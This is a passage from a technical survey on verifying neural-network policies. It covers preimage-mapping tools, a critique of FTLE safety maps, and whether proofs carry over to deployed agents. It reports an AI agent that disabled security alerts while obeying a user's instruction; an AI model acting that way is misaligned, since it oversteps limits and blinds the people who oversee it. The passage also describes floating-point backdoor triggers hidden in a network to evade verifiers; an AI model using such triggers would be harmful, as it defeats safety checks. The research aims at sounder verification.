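| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

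The exact method needed almost two hours for networks with a single hidden layer of 21 units, and it could not handle the Dubin's rejoin network, which has two layers of 256. The coverage figures for VCAS are similar because the researchers set a target of 90% in advance. For Dubin's rejoin, only RF-ProVe reached the same target, while ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues gave PREMAP a target of 75% for this task, which it reached with 677 polytopes in about ten minutes.

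RF-ProVe is not always the fastest. On the lunar lander it took 59 seconds, compared with 12 for ε-ProVe, although ε-ProVe's map had 440 regions and RF-ProVe's had 42.

The experiments behind these figures mapped where a network selects one particular output, such as pushing a cart one way rather than the other. The survey describes the figures as coverage of unsafe inputs, but that output may be correct in many of those states. The benchmark therefore measures how well a tool can map a decision, and engineers still have to specify when the decision is wrong. Each map also covers only a single decision. The Hamilton–Jacobi value maps described earlier account for later steps, but computing them on a grid is practical only with a few state variables.

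### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Nasir and Zenati criticise existing methods for not giving a clear, intuitive picture of global behaviour. Their criticism combines three demands that are often grouped under "interpretable": a person can read the output, the output is faithful to the deployed policy, and it covers every state. A method can meet any two of these without the third.

- **Readable and faithful, but not covering every state:** a counterexample for policy A, or a video of one run.
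- **Readable and covering every state, but not faithful:** the rule "turn whenever an obstacle is within half a metre". It matches both policies in 99% of the box and is wrong exactly where they err. A decision tree that imitates a network can have the same fault, unless engineers deploy the tree itself.
- **Faithful and covering every state, but not readable:** the exact VCAS map with its 131 polytopes, or simply the network's weights.

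Approximate maps are easier to read but lose a little coverage or faithfulness. Whether this is acceptable depends on what they leave out. PREMAP's inner map for VCAS omits about 9% of the true set. If an engineer is mapping errors, the omitted part could contain the worst ones.

### Pictures of high-dimensional behaviour

A map of the robot's two inputs is easy to read, but most agents have more than two inputs. The usual solution is to draw a slice, which varies two inputs and fixes the rest. The VCAS networks in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) have four inputs, but the experiments fix the other aircraft's climb rate at 30, so the resulting maps are slices that give no information about any other climb rate.

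Suppose policy A also measures the robot's speed v, and drives forward when d ≥ 0.8v + |g|. The triangle in the original example is the slice at 0.5 metres per second. The slice at 0.7 metres per second contains no errors, while errors fill 9% of the slice at 0.25. An engineer who draws only the slice at 0.7 metres per second would conclude that the policy always obeys the rule.

A slice is even less useful for following the robot over time. If the robot starts at 0.7 metres per second and brakes, its speed changes and its next state is no longer on the slice, so the slice can't show whether the robot then enters a region of errors. Drawing more slices soon becomes impractical. Each slice varies two of the navigation network's 22 inputs and fixes the other 20, so covering ten values of each fixed input would take 10^20 slices.

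A projection instead marks a point if the policy errs there for any value of the hidden variables. For speeds from 0 to 1 metre per second, the projection of policy A's errors fills 25% of the picture, although the policy errs in only 5.2% of the three-dimensional box. The projection doesn't miss any errors, but it makes them look much more common than they are. Projected trajectories can also mislead. Two robots at the same distance from the obstacle and with the same goal direction may have different speeds, so one turns while the other drives on. In the picture, a deterministic policy then appears to make two different choices in the same state.

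Maps of trajectory separation, which Nasir and Zenati propose, face the same difficulty once the system has more than two or three state variables.

### Do people catch more failures?

People may not understand what a specification implies, even if its format is readable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification that limited how a team of robots could move. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. Each person judged 30 cases and could earn a bonus for correct answers.

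Participants scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to accept what they saw. They were right more often than not about valid specifications (Cohen's d = 0.82, a large effect), but they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed the team to lose (d = −1.12).

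Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right (d = 0.09). The experiment tested specifications, not maps of a learned policy, but its results are a reason not to assume that people can check whatever they can read. The researchers also found 25 papers that described such specifications as interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people.

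Other researchers try to explain individual failures. *ACTER* (2024) presents a program that takes a failed run and searches for a different sequence of actions that would have avoided the failure. For a highway-driving agent, the program found such a sequence for 89% of 247 collisions, compared with 53% for the next best method. These figures don't measure whether seeing the sequences helps people understand the failures better.

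Some studies with human participants did find a benefit. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new kind of summary for teams of agents with a flowchart of each agent's likely tasks. The new summaries helped participants answer questions about how the agents coordinate, although participants showed only a limited preference for them. In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people saw a driving policy's camera image and a short logical description of its neurons' responses, then guessed which of two ways it would steer. They did better than chance, but the paper calls this a minimal experiment. Participants also only had to predict a single action, which is easier than noticing that the action is unsafe.

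*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested a system that lets people ask to see particular kinds of behaviour by a driving agent. Participants rated it useful, but some confused "behind" with "in front of", and others ignored the constraints in a query. Either mistake leads a person to examine the wrong situations.

Some studies measure trust instead of accuracy. For example, *xSRL* (2024) measured how far 270 people trusted explanations of an agent's safety. Trust is a poor substitute for accuracy, since participants in Siu and colleagues' study were confident in many wrong answers.

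None of these experiments gave people a map of unsafe regions. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues argue that compact regions are easier to interpret, but they measure compactness by counting boxes and do not test whether readers find the regions easier to interpret. Researchers could adapt a task from *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), in which participants study a summary of a policy and then predict the agent's actions in states that the summary leaves out. In the adapted task, participants would study a map and then predict whether the policy errs in a new state. Comparing their accuracy with that of people given only a verdict and a counterexample would measure how much the map helps.

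## Do maps of trajectory separation offer an alternative?

Most of the maps in the previous section show single decisions, but Nasir and Zenati propose mapping where the decisions lead. They start runs from neighbouring states, measure how far apart the runs end, and treat the places where runs separate fastest as walls that a good policy has learned to keep around danger.

Their measure is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE), the average exponential rate at which the fastest-separating neighbouring trajectories move apart over a fixed time.

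### From neighbouring starts to an exponent

The flow map Φ takes a starting state s to the state n steps later, so it applies the closed loop f n times:

Φ(s) = f(f(…f(s)…))

Its Jacobian J is a matrix of derivatives, with one column for each starting variable. The column gives the change in the final state per unit of a small change in that variable. A small difference v between two starts therefore becomes about Jv after n steps, and its squared length is vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix in the middle,

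C = JᵀJ

is the Cauchy–Green tensor. Its largest eigenvalue λ is the largest factor by which the squared length of a small difference can grow, so √λ is the largest factor for the length itself. The exponent is the logarithm of this factor, averaged over the steps:

σ(s) = (1/n) ln √λ

Suppose a robot drives half a metre forward at each step while steering away from the line x = 0, where x is its sideways position in metres and y is the distance it has driven:

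x' = x + 0.5 tanh(4x)

y' = y + 0.5

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero, so the robot swerves left if it starts to the left of the line and right if it starts to the right. On the line itself, each step multiplies a small sideways difference by 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and leaves a forward difference unchanged. After four steps, J has 81 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and C has 6,561 and 1. The exponent is

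σ = ¼ ln √6561 = ¼ ln 81 ≈ 1.10

σ is 0.38 at a starting point 10 centimetres to one side of x = 0, and below 0.001 at one a metre away. A map of σ therefore has a narrow ridge along x = 0.

If a thin obstacle, two metres wide and centred on the line, stands two metres ahead of the robot, the robot reaches it at step four. A robot that starts 10 centimetres off the line is 1.7 metres from the line by then and passes the obstacle. If it starts within about 2 centimetres of the line, it swerves too late and crashes. In this case, the ridge marks the most dangerous starting positions.

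The exponent also depends on the horizon. Under the policy u = −20θ − 6ω, the simplified pendulum from the first section always comes to rest. Over one step its exponent is 0.36, because a difference in angle immediately causes an equally large difference in velocity. Over ten steps it is −0.11, since by then neighbouring runs have moved closer together.

### Coherent structures in fluids

Researchers first used these maps to study fluids. Two particles that start side by side in the ocean may end up far apart, so a prediction for a single particle is unreliable. Haller (2015), in *Lagrangian Coherent Structures*, explains that certain surfaces moving with the fluid are much more robust than individual particle paths and shape the patterns that drifting particles form. Haller and Yuan named these surfaces Lagrangian coherent structures in 2000. A repelling structure pushes nearby particles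 away on both sides, and an attracting one draws them in. Haller's examples of these patterns include an extension of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and swimmers carried out by a rip current.

Researchers often look for repelling structures by computing the FTLE forward in time and finding its ridges, which are curves or surfaces where the value is higher than on either side. To look for attracting structures, they run the flow backwards and find the ridges again.

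### Earlier work on controllers

An agent that follows a policy in a current moves like a passive particle in a different current, which combines the water's motion with the agent's own. Krishna, Brunton and Song (2023) used this idea in *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* to map the behaviour of simulated vehicles. The vehicles headed for a goal in a pair of swirling currents up to three times as fast as the vehicles could travel in either coordinate direction. Most of the controllers replanned their route at every step, and one was a reinforcement learning policy.

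Vehicles that started close together on opposite sides of a ridge took different routes and ended at very different distances from the goal. The mathematics explains why. If the cost of a run is the squared distance between its final state and the goal, the gradient of that cost with respect to the start is

2(Φ(s) − goal)ᵀJ

This contains the same matrix J as the exponent, so a small change in the starting point can change the cost greatly where σ is high. Krishna and colleagues suggest using the maps to tune controllers and choose where to release vehicles, but they don't present the maps as proofs of safety.

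*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measured separation over 1,000 steps instead of mapping it. Three kinds of agent, SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3, were trained on seven simulated control tasks. In the simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, neighbouring runs of SAC and TD3 converged. With two-legged walkers and a running cheetah, all three agents showed chaotic behaviour, in which neighbouring runs separated exponentially while staying within a limited region.

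Chaotic behaviour did not always mean poor performance. DreamerV3 earned an average reward of 973 out of 1,000 for keeping a walker standing, although its exponent was 0.169. At that rate, a difference of 10^−4 grows to 1 in about 55 steps. In a walking task, however, tilting the torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start changed SAC's total reward considerably. A positive exponent therefore shows that small differences change the later trajectory, but their effect on reward or safety has to be checked separately.

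### Nasir and Zenati's method

Nasir and Zenati divide the state space into a grid and run a deterministic policy from each grid point for a fixed number of steps. They estimate J by taking the differences between the final states of runs from neighbouring grid points and dividing them by the grid spacing. The total number of simulated steps is the number of grid points times the number of steps per run. This total is manageable in two dimensions but grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

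They expect a safe policy to produce high ridges around obstacles. Finding attracting structures would require running the closed loop backwards, which is generally impossible with a learned policy because several states may lead to the same next state. They instead start many runs at random and make a histogram of where the runs end. Its peaks represent attractors, and a robust policy should have a single dominant peak at the goal.

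Three scores summarise the maps:

- **Mean Boundary Repulsion (MBR)** is the average FTLE over the safe cells next to an obstacle. Nasir and Zenati interpret a high value as a wide safety margin.
- **Aggregated Spurious Attractor Strength (ASAS)** adds up the histogram's peaks outside the goal and divides by the highest peak inside it. It ignores peaks below a chosen fraction of the goal's peak.
- **Temporally-Aware Spurious Attractor Strength (TASAS)** starts new runs from each of those peaks and multiplies the peak by the share of runs that fail to reach the goal. This is meant to separate traps from places that the agent merely passes through.

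Suppose 600 of 1,000 random runs end in the goal cell, 90 end in one other cell and 20 in another, with the rest spread thinly. If the threshold is 5% of the goal's peak, or 30 runs, only the 90-run peak is included, and ASAS is 90/600 = 0.15. TASAS is also 0.15 if runs restarted from that cell never reach the goal, and 0 if they all do. The cell with 20 runs doesn't affect either score, even if the agent is permanently stuck there.

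The method also includes a theorem. Let R be a convex region, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and let σ_max be the supremum of σ in R, the smallest number that σ never exceeds there. For any two starts a and b in R,

‖Φ(b) − Φ(a)‖ ≤ e^(n·σ_max) · ‖b − a‖

To prove this, we move the starting state along the line from a to b. The final state changes by at most ‖J‖ per unit of distance, where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. By the definition of σ, ‖J‖ equals e^(nσ), which is at most e^(n·σ_max) on the line. Adding up the changes along the line gives the bound. Two runs will therefore be within ε of each other at step n if they start less than ε·e^(−n·σ_max) apart.

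The proof is correct if Φ has a continuous derivative throughout R. It shows that the final state changes at a rate of at most e^(n·σ_max), which is a Lipschitz bound like the one described earlier for turning samples into a deterministic guarantee.

### Results in six environments

Nasir and Zenati trained a deep Q-network, which picks the action with the highest estimated future reward, in three two-dimensional grid worlds. The table compares the networks before training and after 1,200 episodes.

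| World | Training episodes | MBR | ASAS | TASAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Wall | 0 | 0.0040 | 21.1217 | 21.0317 |
| Simple Wall | 1,200 | 0.0994 | 0.4427 | 0.0544 |
| Scattered Blocks | 0 | 0.0845 | 515.8000 | 515.8000 |
| Scattered Blocks | 1,200 | 0.0807 | 0.8311 | 0.0550 |
| U-Shape Trap | 0 | 0.0101 | 82.5876 | 82.5876 |
| U-Shape Trap | 1,200 | 0.0911 | 1.2258 | 0.0727 |

The two attractor scores fell sharply in every world as the agents learned to reach the goal. In the U-shaped world, the final ASAS was still above 1, which Nasir and Zenati classify as a critical lack of robustness. TASAS was much lower, and Nasir and Zenati conclude that most of the peaks were places on the way to the goal.

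Nasir and Zenati also analysed trained policies for three standard control tasks. Both attractor scores were 0.0000 for MountainCar, in which a car has to swing out of a valley, and for the pendulum, which must first swing up. For LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad, both were 3.9038. They call the lander's policy "demonstrably unsafe". However, the lander has eight state variables, and they mapped only its position, with the other six fixed at zero, so the map shows little about other speeds and angles.

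The score alone doesn't establish that conclusion, because it measures where runs end and doesn't record crashes. A peak in the histogram specifies only a position. To restart a run there, a program has to choose the speeds and angle, and a lander placed at rest may behave differently from one passing through. Still, the result gives an engineer a good reason to replay the runs that ended away from the pad. Nasir and Zenati say that reward alone would not easily have revealed the problem, but they don't report the policy's reward or how often it crashes.

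### The pendulum certificate

For the pendulum, Nasir and Zenati apply their theorem to a circle of radius 1.60 around the upright resting state. The largest FTLE they computed there was 0.7158 over 20 steps. With a final tolerance of 0.05, the permitted starting difference is

0.05 × e^(−0.7158 × 20) ≈ 3 × 10^−8

The certificate covers a difference of only 3 × 10^−8 radians, which is too small to be of practical use. For a pole one metre long, that difference moves the tip by 30 nanometres. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so rounding the network's inputs can change them by more than the certificate covers.

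The exponent is also puzzling because it implies that some small difference within the circle grows by a factor of 1.65 million in 20 steps, yet Nasir and Zenati describe the pendulum's map as low and flat. The pendulum's speed can't exceed 8 radians per second in either direction, so two runs can be at most about 23 apart after 20 steps, in the combined units of angle and speed. An estimate made on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 therefore couldn't exceed 0.3. A value of 0.7158 would require comparing starting points less than about 0.00002 apart.

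One possible explanation is that the exponent is per second, although Nasir and Zenati's formula uses steps. Twenty steps of this pendulum last one second, so differences would only double in that time. The permitted starting difference would then be about 0.024, roughly 800,000 times as large as with a per-step exponent.

Even a generous certificate of this kind would provide little evidence of safety, because it limits only the distance between two runs at step 20. Two poles that fall over together can satisfy it. An engineer would also need to know that one of the runs is safe at every step, and by what margin.

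### Do the scores measure safety?

In Scattered Blocks, the untrained policy has a higher MBR (0.0845) than the trained one (0.0807). If the score measured how well a policy avoids obstacles, 1,200 episodes of training would have made this agent slightly worse. The difference is small and may be due to chance, since Nasir and Zenati report only one value per stage of training, without the variation across repeated runs. Even so, the score does not distinguish the untrained network from one that has learned to navigate between the blocks.

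This can happen because MBR measures separation, not avoidance. Suppose every robot next to a straight wall drives directly away from it. Neighbouring robots move in parallel, J is the identity matrix and σ is 0, so this safe policy gets the lowest possible score in a grid world. If all the robots drive straight towards the wall instead, σ is also 0 until they hit it.

The steering robot shows the same problem with a high ridge. Replacing the obstacle in the middle with two obstacles, each extending from one to three metres off the line, leaves a two-metre gap there. The robot moves exactly as before, so the FTLE map is identical, but the robot now crashes from about 98% of starts within a metre of the line, compared with about 2% with the single obstacle. The unsafe set doesn't appear in the formula for σ, so a map of σ can't distinguish the two cases.

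MBR is also an average, so it can hide a single boundary cell with a low FTLE. If 99 of 100 boundary cells have an FTLE of 0.1 and the last has 0, the average is 0.099, almost the same as the trained agent's score in Simple Wall. The agent might still drive into the wall every time it starts from that last cell. Reporting the lowest FTLE on the boundary would reveal that cell, but it would also flag cells from which robots retreat in parallel.

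The published algorithm is also incomplete at these cells. It computes final states only for cells outside obstacles, but estimating J at a cell directly to the left of or above an obstacle requires the obstacle cell's final state, which the pseudocode doesn't specify. If a program used the grid's corner as that state, for example, the neighboring cell could show strong separation whatever the policy did.

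Grid worlds also distort the measure because two neighbouring runs can only end in the same cell or at least one cell apart. When a cell's run and both of its neighbours' runs end in the same cell, λ is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, but the algorithm records σ = 0. A place where all runs converge therefore gets the same value as one where they stay side by side.

Nasir and Zenati interpret TASAS inconsistently. By their definition, any value above zero confirms at least one real trap, yet in Simple Wall they take 0.0544 as certifying that the policy has no persistent traps. In Scattered Blocks, they take 0.0550 as evidence of a minor but persistent trap. In the U-shaped world, the score is higher, at 0.0727, but they conclude that the peaks are temporary.

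The definition supports the least favourable reading in all three worlds. Because the policy and the environment are deterministic, all runs restarted from the same cell are identical, so either all of them reach the goal or none do. A positive TASAS therefore means that from at least one peak, the agent never reached the goal in the time allowed. A longer run would show whether it was stuck or only slow.

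### How deterministic and formal is the method?

The histogram of final states is a statistical estimate because it comes from random starts. If one start in 1,000 ends in a trap, 1,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing it. Nasir and Zenati criticise other methods for relying on statistical assumptions, yet two of their three scores depend on a sample, and they give no confidence level for either.

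In a grid world, sampling is easy to avoid because computing the FTLE already involves running the policy from every free cell. Checking these runs for collisions would either prove that the agent is safe over the horizon or list every start that leads to a crash. If the horizon were as long as the number of free cells, the proof would hold forever, because a deterministic run must revisit a cell by then and repeat itself from there. The simulations would then provide a sound and complete verification, and the FTLE would only be a way to display them.

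The theorem requires the supremum of σ over the whole region, but a program finds only the largest estimate on a grid, and a continuous state space has infinitely many starts between the grid points. For the steering robot, a grid with 10-centimetre spacing and a point on the line x = 0 gives a largest exponent of 0.71, whereas the true value is 1.10. With 0.71, the theorem implies that two robots starting 2 centimetres apart end at most 34 centimetres apart. If they start on opposite sides of the line, each 1 centimetre from it, they actually end 1.3 metres apart. A valid certificate would need an upper bound on σ between the grid points, which Nasir and Zenati don't provide.

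Policies that switch between discrete actions cause a different problem. Suppose the robot always moves half a metre to the left when x is negative and half a metre to the right when it is positive. Two starts on opposite sides of the line, a distance h apart, end 4 + h metres apart after four steps. The estimated exponent is

¼ ln((4 + h)/h)

This is 0.93 for a spacing of 10 centimetres and 2.07 for a spacing of 1 millimetre, and it keeps growing as the grid gets finer. Φ has no derivative at the switch, so the theorem doesn't apply to any region that contains the switch. The height of the ridge then depends on the grid as well as the policy. Krishna and colleagues also found ridges where a controller's actions jump, and they suggest using the FTLE to locate such switches.

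The theorem is therefore formal and deterministic, but the numbers Nasir and Zenati put into it are not certified. Their maps are deterministic in the weaker sense that repeating the calculation on the same grid gives the same picture.

### Ridges that are not barriers

Nasir and Zenati describe repelling structures as barriers that nearby trajectories cannot cross. Researchers in fluid mechanics had already shown that an FTLE ridge need not be a repelling structure. Haller gives an example of a steady flow in which the horizontal speed is

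dx/dt = 1 + tanh²x

Every particle in this flow moves to the right at a speed of at least 1. The FTLE map still has a ridge at x = 0 no matter when the calculation starts, so particles constantly cross this supposed barrier. The true repelling structure is a line of particles that moves to the right with the rest of the flow.

This example is close to how Nasir and Zenati use their maps. Their closed loop doesn't change over time either, so the ridge stays in place in the state space, and they interpret it as a fixed wall. An agent that acts in discrete steps can also cross a line without landing on it.

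A ridge may even mark an attracting structure. Karrasch (2013), in *Attracting Lagrangian Coherent Structures on Riemannian manifolds*, analysed a flow that draws particles towards a vertical line while stretching them out along it. Over a short time, the forward FTLE map shows a visible ridge on that line, which would conventionally be interpreted as repelling. Over a period 20 times as long, the visible ridge lies on the horizontal line, which does repel. An engineer who doesn't know the system's time scale can't tell from one map which case applies. Karrasch's result is for two-dimensional flows that preserve area, whereas a policy that gathers runs at a goal shrinks area. But the ambiguity arises because the FTLE measures how much neighbouring states separate and not in which direction, and this is also true for policies.

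Differences in speed can produce high values too. Suppose robots drive parallel to a wall at constant speeds, and each robot's speed is one metre per step higher for every metre it is from the wall. Two neighbours at different distances from the wall move apart along it, but neither gets closer to the wall or further from it. Over 20 steps, σ is 0.15, which is higher than every MBR in the table, even though the wall does not repel the robots.

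According to *Do Finite-Size Lyapunov Exponents Detect Coherent Structures?* (2013), ridges often indicate repelling or attracting structures, but they can also produce false positives and false negatives. Further tests along a ridge can remove the false positives, but finding the missed structures requires methods that don't start from ridges. *A variational theory of hyperbolic Lagrangian Coherent Structures* provides stricter criteria by looking for the surfaces that most strongly repel or attract their surroundings in the direction perpendicular to themselves. These criteria use both the directions and the amounts of stretching described by C. Nasir and Zenati already compute C, so they could obtain the directions with little extra work, but they use only its largest eigenvalue.

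*A Critical Comparison of Lagrangian Methods for Coherent Structure Detection* (2017) adds that the FTLE usually doesn't show a sharp boundary around vortices. This could matter for an agent that gets stuck circling in one area, since the edge of that area may not appear as a ridge.

### Where the maps can help

These objections count against using the maps as proofs. Fluid researchers know the FTLE's faults and still use it. Allshouse and Peacock (2015) call it a straightforward and popular way to gain "some insight" into two-dimensional flows, even though more rigorous methods exist.

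An engineer could use the maps in the same way, to decide where to test more closely. A ridge shows where a small sensor error or push may send the agent somewhere else. For the steering robot with one obstacle, extra tests near the ridge would quickly find the narrow band of starting states that lead to a crash. The engineer would still need ordinary tests elsewhere, because trajectories from a whole group of neighbouring states can run into an obstacle without separating.

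The histogram helps find places where an agent gets stuck, which an average reward can hide. An engineer can then replay the runs that end there. The simulations for both kinds of map are simple to run and need no access to the network's weights.

Engineers can also use separation as a training signal. Young and Pugeault penalized DreamerV3 during training when its predicted trajectories spread apart. This lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks but made it negative in only one. When they added noise to the agent's observations, the new version earned more reward than the original in four of six tasks and about the same in the other two.

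Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, applied the idea to a classifier that moves each input through a continuous flow before assigning it to a class. In two dimensions, the FTLE ridges closely followed the boundary between the two classes. But training a network with a penalty on high exponents throughout the flow lowered the exponents almost everywhere and hardly changed the classifications. Two networks can therefore classify inputs almost identically and have quite different FTLE values, which is another reason not to compare policies by an average such as MBR.

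No published study appears to have replicated Nasir and Zenati's results or tested their scores on other agents. A useful test would be to train many policies for the same task and compare their MBR and TASAS with how often they crash or get stuck. Corsi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the violation rate, using six aircraft networks.

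## Do proofs and tests carry over to deployed agents, including language models?

A proof that a policy is safe carries over to the deployed agent only if the deployed program computes what the verifier assumed, the environment behaves as modeled, and the specification rules out everything engineers want to prevent. If any of these conditions fails, the agent can be unsafe even though the proof is correct.

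### Rounding and the order of addition

Verifiers usually reason about a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of binary digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, which gives

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

A network adds up many products for each output. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and on parallel hardware it can vary from one run to the next.

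Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns every output that the deployed program can produce. They prove that the first does not imply the second. They also hid triggers in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One trigger is a unit that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The network behaves normally in a 64-bit verifier, but on a 32-bit system the trigger activates and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

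Three other triggers depend on the order in which numbers are added. Szász and colleagues ran them in eight setups, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor and batches of one or ten images. In one case, reducing the batch from ten images to one on the same graphics processor was enough to set off the hidden behaviour. They then tested the networks with eight verifiers in ten configurations.

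| Trigger | Setups that activated it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Any with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Because these networks were built to deceive, the table doesn't show how often rounding matters in an ordinary policy. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found failures without tampering with a network's weights. They adjusted an image's brightness until a verifier could only just prove that small changes to the pixels wouldn't alter the image's classification. Then they searched the permitted changes for one where rounding would alter it, and found images that the real program misclassified despite the proof.

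Those failures lie extremely close to a decision boundary. An engineer who trusts the source of a network can guard against them by requiring a safety margin that exceeds the largest possible rounding error. A margin doesn't help against sabotage, because a hidden trigger can turn a single rounding difference into any change in behaviour.

Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the deployed program's order of operations, precision and rounding rules, and making the verifier follow them exactly. Interval bounds then cover the program's actual output. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that produces the most extreme sum. They suspect this is NP-hard and don't offer a verifier that does it. Requiring a fixed order is reasonable for a small controller on one processor core, but much harder for a language model spread over many graphics processors.

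### When the model is wrong

In the 2025 closed-loop competition, whether one controller met its requirement depended on how its timing was modelled. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the pole starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians and must lean no more than 1 radian from half a second onwards. The network, which learned by imitating another controller, updates its push every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV) proved that it meets the requirement. A fifth, immrax, can only analyse controllers that update their push continuously. With continuous updates, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report, a simulated pole from the corner of the starting set was still leaning too far at half a second.

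Each verdict is correct for its own model. They probably differ because a held push reflects an earlier state, when the pole leaned further, so the sampled controller pushes slightly harder on the way up. Real controllers work in samples, so the model behind the four proofs is more realistic. But an engineer might install a much faster processor, expecting only an improvement, and bring the system closer to the version that fails.

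In the competition's version of VCAS, the collision-avoidance system for pilots, the pilot can follow each piece of advice with several different accelerations, and the verification result depends on which one the pilot chooses. For one starting descent rate, 22.5 feet per second, all four tools that tried the benchmark proved that the aircraft keeps its distance if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. Three of them also considered a pilot who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, and all three found a violation.

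Even the physical constants can differ from reality. The pendulum benchmark sets gravity to 1 and both mass and length to 0.5, while gravity on Earth is about 9.8 m/s². This is harmless in a competition between tools, but anyone who wanted to apply the proof to a real pendulum would have to redo it.

A proof that an agent stays safe forever can fail to carry over to the real system if the model omits a small detail. The simplified pendulum with the policy u = −20θ − 6ω has a barrier function, so from rest at θ = 0.05 it stays safe for any number of steps. But if the real motor responds three steps late and does nothing before then, the pole enters the unsafe set at step 13, even though the policy and the barrier function are unchanged.

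Engineers can allow for such errors by adding a disturbance to the model. The pendulum's function V halves at every step, so √V, which behaves like a distance from the resting state, is multiplied by 1/√2. At the edge of the certified region, √V falls from 0.05 to 0.035, leaving a margin of 0.015 for errors. An error e in the velocity adds at most √0.1 · e, so the proof holds for any velocity error up to about 0.046 per step. This is nearly half the effect of the strongest push, a generous allowance for friction or a slightly longer pole. The late motor exceeds this limit at the first step, when the missing push causes a velocity error of 0.1.

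The proof then depends on the claim that the error never exceeds 0.046. Engineers can derive such a limit from physics when they understand the system well. Otherwise they have to estimate it from measurements, and the estimate may not hold in conditions that nobody has sampled. Assuming a larger limit is safer, but the verifier can then certify fewer states.

### Collisions and harm

A collision is easy to specify because the state contains all the information needed to recognise one. In the competition's navigation task, the robot hits a square obstacle when both its coordinates are between 1 and 2. For two aircraft, the benchmark defines a near-collision as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A verifier can check whether a set of states overlaps either region.

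Nobody can write "harm" as a list of inequalities in this way. Whether an action harms someone may depend on who that person is, what they wanted, what they do next and what would have happened otherwise. A robot's position and speed include none of this. The same paragraph about the toxic dose of a medicine can help a nurse and endanger a person in crisis. Even when people know all the facts, they disagree about some cases.

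Engineers can measure a substitute for harm, but the substitute may reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies a rule against collisions. Refusal rates have the same flaw as a measure of a chatbot's safety, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers declining to engage with a user in crisis a failure in itself.

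Ordinary instructions are incomplete specifications too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the company's monitoring system and disabled security alerts. This arguably followed the instruction's wording, but the user had presumably not thought to rule out that reading.

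Another option is to train a second network to recognise harm and define the unsafe set as everything it flags. A verifier could in principle use this definition, since a network is a precise mathematical object. But the proof would cover only the harm that the second network recognises, and an agent trained to earn reward may learn to cause harm that the network misses.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

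Some researchers want to extend proofs far beyond robots and aircraft. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", in which a verifier produces a checkable proof that an AI system meets a safety specification according to a world model. The world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made the stronger claim in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. On this view, tests alone are too weak because a capable system may find failures that no tester imagined.

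Sceptics reply that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. They point out that no drone comes with a proof that it can't hurt anyone, even though such a proof would be worth a lot of money. They also cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its software for internal faults, but had no proof that the rover would land safely. Bad weather, broken parts or errors in the model of the atmosphere could still have made the landing fail.

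The objection is strongest for biology. Proving that a machine can't produce harmful DNA would require predicting what any given sequence does in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simplified cell. The sceptics add that even a perfect proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the physical machine matches the design, and checking this could require taking the machine apart.

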